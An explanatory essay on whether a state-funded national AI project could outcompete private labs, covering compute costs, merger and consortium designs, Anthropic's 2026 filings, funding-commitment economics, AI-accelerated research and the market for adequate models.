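# Whether a national AI project can outcompete a private AI lab

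## What a national AI project is and what it would have to beat

In a national AI project, a government starts, largely funds and directs the development of advanced artificial intelligence, whether its own employees or companies do the work. Its rivals are private labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop leading AI models with investors' money and their own revenue. Private labs have developed nearly all of the most capable models so far. Some people think a government could overtake them if it kept funding a project for long enough, and several governments have begun funding their own AI models.

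Whether a state could "outcompete" a private lab depends on what it is trying to win. It might want to build the most capable model in existence. It might want the largest share of the market, so that businesses and the public choose its model and pay for it. Or it might only want enough AI for its own army, tax office and hospitals, on terms that no other country can withdraw. (This last aim often goes by the name of sovereign AI.)

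A project can easily meet one of these goals and miss another. Chessen and Martell (2025) point out in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the Manhattan Project, which built the US atomic bomb during the Second World War, was a classified military effort with a single use. It produced the most powerful weapon in the world and gave the US government what it wanted. It won no market because it had nothing to sell, and the later civilian nuclear industry spread slowly, in part because the public associated it with the bomb. An AI project could have the opposite result, producing a model that every ministry uses but no expert would rank near the top.

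### Why the models cost so much

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which researchers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4, two generations later, at 2 × 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times as much. Developers kept increasing compute because bigger models trained on more data got better in a fairly predictable way, a regularity known as scaling laws. The compute comes from specialised chips, which need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Belfield counted only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain. A single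 training run can tie up a large fraction of a lab's computers for months.

In 2024, Belfield projected from the same trend that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of 2024-standard chips, 5 gigawatts of power (about what a city of a million people uses) and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. At that price, only the richest companies and states could keep competing. Belfield was open about the assumptions behind this argument. It would be much weaker if scaling stopped producing worthwhile gains, or if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made giant data centres unnecessary. A state, like any other competitor, could then catch up for far less money.

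A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is far from one now. Belfield instead defines frontier models by training compute. That suits a regulator, who can count chips before a training run starts but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. It suits a contest between a state and a company less well, because it would exclude a model that reached the same ability with less compute.

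Some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt these open-weight models, and keep using them whatever the developer later decides. A government can therefore run a working model on its own machines without paying to train one from scratch. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private and sell access, much of it priced by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), tokens brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and subscriptions brought in a smaller part. Processing customers' tokens also takes chips, so a lab's computing bill covers much more than training.

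### The forms a national project can take

The most literal form of a national AI project is a state-run laboratory, in which the government hires the researchers, controls the data centres and trains the model itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists this as one of three routes to a US project, along with nationalising the existing developers and forming a public-private partnership. A new state laboratory starts with no model, few staff and no customers, and has to bid for chips and researchers against the labs it is trying to beat.

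A national project may also not be built for speed. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) took the extreme case, a single US project under direct government control, and used expert interviews to work out how to make it safe. The design includes a board with legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models, fixed risk thresholds at which work must stop, and a standing option to leave the race if the evidence turns bad. These measures may be good to have, but they can slow or stop the project, and a private rival might not adopt them.

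A second way to create a national project is to merge the private labs, by consent or by force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast something like this for the United States in 2024. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a legal path that would not involve seizing any company. Under the Defense Production Act, a US law on industrial mobilisation, the president can compel firms to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. The government could use those powers to take over the supply of computing, which could make frontier training impossible outside its own project. People disagree about whether it could do so in practice, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

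*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, gives reasons to doubt that a full takeover will happen. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion at the time, and Nvidia, the main chip designer, $3 trillion. Their AI labs were closely tied to the rest of their businesses, and a takeover would have met fierce resistance from shareholders and in court. The essay predicts that Washington will instead add controls one at a time, such as security rules, limits on customers and oversight of staff, until regulation is hard to tell apart from nationalisation. One reader objected that these obstacles would stop a government that sees AI as a normal technology, but that one frightened enough of superintelligence would overcome them. The reply was that governments care more about control than ownership, and can get the control they want without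 buying anything. That seems right for military uses, but it is a weaker answer if the government wants to decide which models get trained at all.

A forced merger lets the national project eliminate its domestic private competitors on the first day by absorbing them, without having built anything better. After that, the project's quality can be tested only against foreign labs.

In a state-funded consortium, the companies continue to exist and work together using public money. Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would start with a pilot project, increase investment depending on the pilot's results, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. The main incentive to join would be access to scarce chips. If the last step succeeded, the consortium would become a voluntary merger.

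Governments have lately shown more interest in owning shares. In June 2026 President Trump said the United States might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Washington already held stakes in Intel and IBM, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have a 50 percent stake in the AI companies, but no legal mechanism existed, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly suggesting that the government get 5 percent of each leading company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times).

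Such a stake changes who profits from a model but not who builds it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts these stakes as an early form of nationalisation but wants them kept passive, with the shares held in a ring-fenced fund, voting rights capped or suspended, and no government say over what the models produce. A government that followed this advice would neither start nor steer the work, so it would be an investor without a national project. Kalash also warns that a state may regulate a company less strictly if it owns shares in it, which could strengthen the labs a national project would have to beat.

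Finally, a government can subsidise a national champion, a domestic company that it supplies with money, computing or guaranteed orders in the hope that the company becomes a serious competitor. India's government funds computing for domestic developers through its IndiaAI Mission, and Kalash cites reports that the government could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. South Korea's programmes also back domestic companies. A champion is both a private lab and an instrument of a national project, so its success could be credited to both the state and the market.

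### The 2024 recommendation to Congress

The idea reached Congress through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect US security. All 12 members voted for the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains".

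The recommendation came with two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the funding to pay for them. Multi-year contracts matter because Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, while a data centre takes years to build and pay off. The secretary of defense would also put a "DX rating" on items in what the Commission called the AI ecosystem. DX is the higher of two grades in a Pentagon priority system, and suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others, so the project would get scarce chips before private buyers did.

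Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the money would go to companies. The recommendation includes no federal laboratory, no budget figure and no rule about who would own the resulting model. The proposed project looks most like a state-funded consortium, or possibly just a set of very large orders placed with the leading labs, in which case it would be financing its supposed rivals. The Commission clearly wanted the most capable model, since its goal was for the United States to reach AGI first. Chessen and Martell, who would prefer an open civilian programme like Apollo, replied that a country gains more from applying AI widely than from inventing it.

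Two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February, when Congress and the Trump administration had little interest in regulating the industry and were keen to beat China. The US government has since started the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI for science.

### The private labs at the end of 2026

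The strongest models on public sale at the end of 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading labs have stronger ones they have not released. A government that matched the best model it could buy would still be behind those labs, and it could not easily measure how far behind from outside.

The order among the labs changes as well. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) describes Anthropic as a former underdog that had pulled ahead of OpenAI on several fronts by June. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time. A state that set out in 2024 to beat the leading lab would probably have targeted OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

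Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public, so they show in unusual detail what such a rival earns and spends. The figures below come from its amended securities filing of November 2, 2026, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
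| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

A year earlier, quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. The company blamed the operating loss mainly on about $5 billion of computing that it had bought at short notice, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge and pay in shares, the business had a profit margin of 15 percent. Price competition had also begun to show, as lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

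The net loss was far larger, $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting entry. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the liability on its books grew as the company's value rose. Cash is a better measure of how long the company can keep operating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found in the original October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It could therefore take a long time for a government to win by waiting for Anthropic to run out of money.

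The size of Anthropic's spending commitments might change that. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments that the total leaves out, bringing the sum to more than $1 trillion. That equals about 15 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company's $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would cover about a seventh of it, so the rest has to come from growth or new investors.

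A state would not have to match that sum to build a good model, since much of the capacity will presumably go to serving paying customers. But it would be buying chips and data centres in the same market. Anthropic told investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, and it plans to replace the short-term computing with multi-year capacity as its own data centres open. A government with the contracting authority that the Commission asked for could sign similarly long deals. One that had to renew its AI budget every year might pay the higher short-term price.

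## Arguments for and against sustained state funding

Cheaper long-term contracts are one of several advantages that people claim for a patient state. Together these make up an argument that a government can start behind the private labs and still pass them:

1. Money and electricity limit progress in AI, because bigger training runs produce better models.
2. A state can command more of both than any company can.
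3. A state can wait decades for a return, while investors want theirs sooner.
4. A state has powers that companies lack. It can put its orders ahead of other buyers', speed up permits and use its intelligence services against spies.
5. The state will keep its commitment for as long as the project needs it.

If all of these hold, the state should eventually have the most capable model, though it might still fail to sell it. A state that only wants AI for its own ministries may not need all of them to hold. The promise of lasting commitment matters most, because a huge budget that ends after four years does little for a project planned for fifteen.

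### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known case for a government project is *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his account, rapid progress and one or two frightening demonstrations, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own, convince the US government that AI will decide wars. The leading labs then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement would probably look like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government.

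Aschenbrenner argued for a national AI project mostly on grounds of security and control. He argued that a startup could not stop Chinese spies from copying its model, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also doubted that competing labs would slow down when safety required it, and he wanted the Western democracies to combine their scientists and chips. He did not think the state would be better at research. He called himself a big believer in the private sector and expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted".

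He said little about long-term funding. His precedent was the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks of ignoring the pandemic. That was a crash programme, so it offers little support for the case for 20 years of steady funding.

The forecast still has a year or two to run. His expectation that AI would bring in more than $100 billion a year by about now looks reasonable, given that Anthropic alone was earning at an annual rate of about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The government has moved less. In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts. Trump had not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay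 Clayton* (2026) describes plans for outreach to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Although an intelligence chief leads it, the force is far from a merged laboratory at a secret site.

In *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy who would build the first AI system that speeds up leading research teams' work on algorithms tenfold, assuming that it appears in the United States by 2035. A project counted as the government's only if officials decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. On average, the participants gave such a project a 34 percent chance, with a 90 percent range of 11 to 61. The experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28, and a three-hour workshop hardly changed anyone's mind. These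 figures don't test Aschenbrenner's date, since a government project could exist in 2028 and still lose to a private lab, but they suggest that informed people find a government win plausible but less likely than not.

Aschenbrenner also called the project inevitable. An early critic accepted his assumptions about spending, capability and military importance but thought the conclusion did not follow. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but no government ran a secret crash programme to develop it. Armies bought electricity, steel and computing from an open industry and kept only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. AI could develop the same way if a model is an ingredient that users combine with their own data and tools, whereas a government takeover makes more sense if the model is a complete weapon as soon as training ends.

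A reader answered that AI has a choke point that electricity lacked. Training a leading model might take a $100 billion cluster of chips, and a spy could then steal the model. So far the market looks more like what the critic described, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue by selling tokens to customers who use them for their own purposes. Theft is a real risk, but a government could guard the private labs without owning them.

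### Money, staff and unpublished methods

Training a frontier model takes a lot of money, people who have done it before, and methods that the labs do not publish. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, wrote in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that most of the prominent researchers had moved to a few private labs, and that nearly all the leading teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. He wanted the government to coordinate and protect the labs, much as it had worked with vaccine makers during the pandemic, and to fund some research of its own.

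Anthropic evidently believes that some of its unpublished methods would help a rival that already has chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Its stated purpose was to withhold secrets that might help other developers move faster.

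The reply is that know-how spreads as researchers change jobs and methods leak, and that a government can match the labs' salaries or hire the labs themselves as contractors. Hiring the labs seems the most realistic option. Participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop gave a consortium led by the government a 14 percent chance of building the system, a single private contractor 9 percent and a government laboratory 4 percent. They thought officials would prefer less coercive arrangements that gave the government access to private talent. But a contractor's staff also learn from the work, so the state may be paying to improve the company it hopes to overtake.

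Large states can tax and borrow more than any lab can raise, but legislators may not vote for the money. The workshop's participants listed tight budgets among the main obstacles.

Rising costs also won't necessarily drive private competitors out, which matters for a state that plans to outlast them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 research note from Forethought, argues that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both cover their costs. By the same reasoning, a market can support *n* equal competitors as long as total revenue divided by *n* exceeds the cost of one project. A government waiting for the labs to fail therefore needs their revenue to fall short, because high costs alone won't be enough.

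### Pooled computing against slower organisation

Merging the domestic labs would give a government a lot of computing power at once. If five labs of equal size merged, the project would have five times the chips of any one of them. Forethought's researchers could not tell whether this would speed up American AI development.

They thought pooling chips could speed up a merged project, but that it could be slowed by more bureaucracy, less innovation because there would be fewer projects, and possible Chinese interference, such as a blockade of Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production is located. China might also merge its own labs in response, in which case the United States could speed up without gaining a lead. Their best guess, held with little confidence, was that a merger would be bad overall, mainly because it would give one small group so much power, with no rival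 expert enough to expose abuses. That guess would therefore stand even if the merged project were faster.

One reader thought the most important effect of centralising had been overlooked: it would slow progress massively. Asked about the Manhattan Project, the reader replied that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so it is evidence about starting an effort but little evidence about merging existing ones. The reader preferred the example of nuclear fusion. Many groups tried different designs in the 1960s. Then supporters of the tokamak, a large doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government money for about half a century, and progress became extremely slow.

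Others in the discussion disputed this history. They thought fusion had needed better magnets, materials and electronics than were then available, and that governments may have centralised the research because it was so hard. The reply was that many of today's private fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which someone could have tried earlier. This disagreement is hard to settle, and it probably shouldn't change anyone's view on AI very much.

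A general worry about merging research teams is that it leaves fewer independent attempts at an advance. Suppose each independent team has a 20 percent chance of finding the next big advance. With five teams, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A merged team would need to raise its chance from 20 to 67 percent to match that. Real labs are less independent than this, since their founders and staff often trained at the same places and copy each other's results, so the loss from merging them would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

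Competition also reveals which managers are good. Research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, experiments and debugging, and nobody knows in advance who will make them best. Anthropic was the underdog to OpenAI until recently. If a government had merged the two in 2024, it might well have put the wrong people in charge and never found out.

All of this counts against a merger. A new national laboratory that leaves the private labs alone adds a team, and so increases the number of bets, but it gives up the pooled chips, which were the main reason to expect a state to win. A government could try to get some of both benefits by funding rival teams inside one project. Forethought's researchers suggest another compromise, in which a central project does only the initial training and safety tests, and many private companies adapt and sell its models. That would keep competition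 among the sellers, but the most expensive stage would still depend on a single team.

### Powers that companies lack

Besides issuing priority orders like those in the Commission's 2024 proposal, a government can quickly approve its own data centres and power lines. Most countries can use these powers only within their own borders. Canada could speed up a power station project in Alberta, but it could not requisition chips bound for Texas.

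Protection against espionage may be the hardest advantage for a company to match. A thief who copies a model's parameters has the whole product. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing them. Aschenbrenner wanted extreme vetting, constant monitoring, offices built for classified work and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Those measures would make hiring harder and could keep the model off the market for a while, although Aschenbrenner expected private companies to develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed.

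A government can also protect private labs. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why the US government could not secure several projects, or set strict standards and make the labs pay to meet them. They add that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that a very large one would have more people and buildings to protect.

A reader of the note countered that having several labs gives a thief several chances. If a spy agency had a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single national project, but only a 33 percent chance at each of three labs because it had to divide its effort, it would steal from at least one of the three about 70 percent of the time (1 − 0.67³). The reader made these numbers up, and the calculation counts a theft from the weakest lab as just as serious as one from the strongest. The argument is still a fair reason to think that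 a merged project could be safer.

These powers give a national project no advantage over a lab that has them too, so the state would have to withhold them from the lab or use its authority to hold the leader back. One measure on Forethought's list would hold the leader back by requiring it to sell competitors the parameters of any model that used a tenth or less of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model. Forethought proposed this to stop one project from dominating the world, but it would also keep a national project fairly close to the frontier even if its own research went badly.

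### Keeping the promise and knowing when to stop

A state's willingness to wait for returns, supposedly its special strength, becomes an advantage only once private investors give up on AI. So far they have been quite patient. They have kept funding Anthropic, for example, although its spending commitments far exceed its revenue.

The state must also still be willing to pay when that point comes. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why this is difficult. A government can choose the best plan today and have a good reason to abandon it later, even if its aims stay the same and it learns nothing new. Their paper made this problem, called "time inconsistency", a standard idea in economics.

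One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there and the government saves the cost of dams, so the government announces that it will never build dams. But once people have built houses there, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this, so they build on the flood plain and get their dams.

In the paper's two-period model, the government's success depends on people's actions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and on its own policies, π₁ and π₂. A government planning from the start takes into account that people choose *x*₁ partly by guessing what π₂ will be. By the second period, *x*₁ has already happened, so the government drops that effect from its calculation. It then picks a different π₂ unless the dropped term is zero, which would mean that early decisions don't depend on expected policy or that this dependence doesn't affect the government's success.

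A supplier might build data centres for a national AI project because the government has promised 15 years of orders. Once they are built, the supplier can't recover its investment, and the government can press for lower prices or spend the promised money on hospitals instead. A supplier that expects this will want more of the payment in advance, or won't build.

Elections make the problem worse because the next government may have different aims. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that President Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month he took office. This shows how quickly an unprotected commitment can end, though a signed contract is harder for a president to cancel than an executive order.

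Governments can protect a national AI project's funding by signing multi-year contracts with cancellation fees, putting the money into a fund at the start, or writing the programme into law. All of these make it harder for a future government to stop paying, including when the project is going badly.

In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai described state firms in socialist economies that could lose money year after year because the state could not stop covering their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected a rescue paid less attention to costs and to what customers wanted.

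Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin, in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), showed that a funder can keep financing a bad project even without political favouritism. In an invented example, a slow project needs two rounds of $1 billion each and eventually pays back $1.5 billion. It is a bad investment at the start because it loses $500 million overall. Once the first billion is spent, however, a second billion brings in $1.5 billion, so a funder that can afford the second round does best to finish the project. Applicants know this and bring their slow projects to that funder.

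A small lender with only $1 billion would need a partner for the second round. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, sharing the proceeds gives the first lender less reason to monitor the project, which lowers the payoff so much that no partner wants to join. The small lender's lack of money therefore makes its threat to stop funding believable, and people with slow projects don't apply because they can foresee that the funding would end.

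A patient funder can also have an advantage in the model, because lenders who never pay for a second round turn away projects that are slow but excellent. In a modified version of the example, some slow projects pay back $4 billion, a profit of $2 billion, but the funder can't tell which ones. Finishing every project then makes money on average if more than one slow project in five is excellent. But a funder known for its patience will also attract weak applicants, who may push the share back below one in five.

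A late AI model loses value as competitors improve theirs, whereas a bridge that opens five years late still carries traffic. A language model that was meant to lead the world in 2027 may be worth little in 2032. A funder who looked only at the remaining costs and benefits would often cancel such a project, but a government that has staked its reputation on it may find it much harder to cancel.

The usual answer is to fund the project in stages, as in Belfield's plan, where a pilot's results determine how much investment follows. This works only if someone outside the project judges the results and the government accepts the verdict. It also conflicts with suppliers' desire for commitments that do not depend on results. The government could ease this conflict by making long-term commitments to power stations and buildings, which any team can use, while requiring research teams to compete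 again for funding every year or two.

### Whether patience pays if AI speeds up AI research

The case for waiting assumes that a follower's position does not get much worse each year. That may be wrong if the leading labs can use their own models to develop better ones faster.

METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speedup is highly uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to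 1.4 when they included other labs' models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is roughly a doubling of overall progress that AI plausibly explains. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

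Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed the unusually good result of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI had completed 91.3 percent of DeepMind's code changes by September, but that it worked almost alone, with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, on only 11.9 percent of the requests to merge code. People still set the direction or made corrections in the rest.

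In an interview on November 29 that Huxiu also describes, the head of Google DeepMind said that earlier models had helped design, develop and test the next generation, and gave this as a reason for Gemini 4's strong results. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a model might help at every stage without making the whole process much faster, but they give different reasons for the same success. The October account probably deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while the November one rests on an executive's description of the company's own product. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic somewhat, but the evidence for DeepMind is mixed.

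How much a lab's speed-up matters to a state depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. Suppose a national project starts one year behind a lab and moves at the old pace. If the lab moves at 1.1 times that pace, the gap after three years is 1.3 years of old-pace progress. At twice the pace it is 4 years, and at 2.9 times it is 6.7. In the last two cases, a state that promised steady funding for decades would mostly be paying for a project that fell further and further behind. Aschenbrenner thought a government project should start a couple of years before any such acceleration, and on these numbers a late start is hard to make up.

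The sum leaves out the state's ability to buy or rent AI models, which would speed up its own researchers. How much this helps depends on whether labs will sell to a competitor, and on how far the models they sell lag behind the ones they keep for themselves.

AI also can't speed up every part of research. Huxiu invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science which says that if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Even if AI did 80 percent of the work instantly, research would go only five times as fast, because the other 20 percent would take as long as before. Large training runs still take months, and chip orders and data centres can take years. Public money, quick permits and priority orders help most with these parts of the work. If these parts become the main limit on progress, a state with plenty of power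 and chips could catch up.

A government could also slow the labs down. On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that US law impose a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days on newly trained breakthrough models, during which a lab could not use them to develop their successors. A national project without such a model could keep working during that period and gain up to three months on the leader with each new generation. A project that had caught up would have to wait too, unless the law exempted it.

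## The argument that an adequate model is enough

A state that never catches up with the leading labs may still get most of what it wants from AI. For many tasks it needs only an adequate model, meaning one below the frontier that does the task so well that its user would gain little from a better one. A tax office that sorts letters by subject, for example, gains very little from a model that can also prove theorems. Once a model is adequate, buyers choose on price, convenience and control over the model, and a government may be able to compete on these without leading the field.

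People often made this argument in 2026 about Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* quoted an investor who expected open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5 percent for OpenAI or Anthropic. Airbnb built its customer service agent on 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen, which its chief executive praised as fast and cheap, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) applies the argument to countries such as Britain and Canada, claiming that models close to the best are good enough for nearly all uses, from manufacturing to healthcare, except some military ones.

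A share of queries can be very different from a share of value. Suppose 95 out of 100 queries are easy and worth $1 each, and the other five are hard and worth $50 each. The five hard queries make up 72 percent of the total value, so a lab that handled only those would still have a good business.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a user has one task and picks the model with the highest value of

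*v* · min(*q*, *q*\*) − *p*

Here *q* is the model's quality, *q*\* is the task's threshold, *v* is what the user gains from each point of quality up to the threshold, and *p* is the price. min(*q*, *q*\*) is the smaller of the two, so quality above the threshold adds nothing.

In an invented example, a frontier model has a quality of 90 and costs $30 a month, while an adequate model has a quality of 60 and costs $5. Each useful point of quality is worth $1 a month to the user.

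| | Easy task (*q*\* = 50) | Hard task (*q*\* = 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 50 − 30 = $20 | 90 − 30 = $60 |
| Adequate model | 50 − 5 = $45 | 60 − 5 = $55 |

The user with the easy task chooses the adequate model, and would do so even if it were only a cent cheaper. The user with the hard task narrowly prefers the frontier model, but would switch if the adequate model's quality rose from 60 to 66, which is still far below the threshold. A cheap model only has to get close enough for its lower price to make up for the shortfall.

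The result for the hard task depends heavily on *v*. If each point is worth 50 cents, the user prefers the adequate model, which leaves them with $25, compared with $15 for the frontier model. If each point is worth $10, the frontier model leaves the user $275 a month better off than the adequate one, and a government could not win this user over even by giving the adequate model away.

The formula favors the adequate model on hard tasks because it gives partial credit. A program that almost works may be worth nothing, even though two-thirds of a good summary may be worth having.

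It also leaves out the cost of changing suppliers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that users pay more for closed models partly because these are reliable, fit into their existing software and save them the trouble of moving. In the example, the user with the easy task gains $25 a month by switching, so a move that takes $300 of staff time pays for itself after a year. Large savings can outweigh the cost of moving, and the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

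A government may value control enough to change the result. If a ministry would pay an extra $10 a month for a model that no foreign government can switch off, the adequate model is worth $65 on the hard task and beats the frontier model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force such a shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading frontier model (Leicht 2026, *The Moonshot*). It acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, but users in allied countries also lost access.

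### Earlier economic models of quality and price

Economists call products like these vertically differentiated, meaning that everyone agrees which one is better but people differ in how much they will pay for it. The standard model comes from Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). A buyer's gain from a product of quality *q* is θ*q* minus its price, where θ measures how much that buyer cares about quality, as *v* does above. Each buyer moves up the range until one more unit of quality would cost more than θ. The model has no threshold above which extra quality stops mattering, so every buyer would take the best version if all versions cost the same.

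Mussa and Rosen point out that the value of quality could also rise more and more slowly, and that this would only change the units for measuring quality. Changing the units doesn't work if every task has its own threshold, because no single set of units fits them all. *Technology Evolution*, a later model of how products develop, comes closer to the adequacy argument because its buyers gain less and less from each improvement until they are "technologically satisfied". It offers an explanation for why the performance of digital products often keeps rising while their price stays the same.

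Mussa and Rosen also found that a monopolist almost always sells lower quality to its less eager customers than they would buy in a competitive market. Suppose casual users value each point of quality at $1 and professionals value it at $2. A lab sells a basic model of quality 50 for $50 and a premium one of quality 90. A professional values the premium model at $180 but would gain $50 from the basic one (2 × 50 − 50), so the lab can charge at most $130 for the premium model. If the lab cuts the basic model to quality 40 and charges $40 for it, it can raise the premium price to $140.

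If an outside model of quality 60 is also available for $5, a professional would gain $115 from it, so the lab can charge only $65 for its premium model. A national model could therefore halve the price that professionals pay without winning any of them as customers. A government might reasonably count that as a benefit, although market share would not reflect it.

Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation extends this argument to how markets change over time. *What is disruptive innovation* (Christensen, 2015) argues that leading companies often give less demanding customers more performance than they need, which lets in a newcomer with a "good enough" product. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces the theory to a study of disk-drive makers. New companies brought out drives that were worse by the usual measures but smaller and lighter. The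 leaders had little reason to respond, because the new drives promised lower margins and the leaders' best customers could not use them. Such newcomers then improve their products and move upmarket.

If the level of capability a task requires stays fixed, a leading AI lab has an advantage on that task only until its followers reach the same level. A lab with a one-year lead would have to keep finding new tasks that cheaper models can't do.

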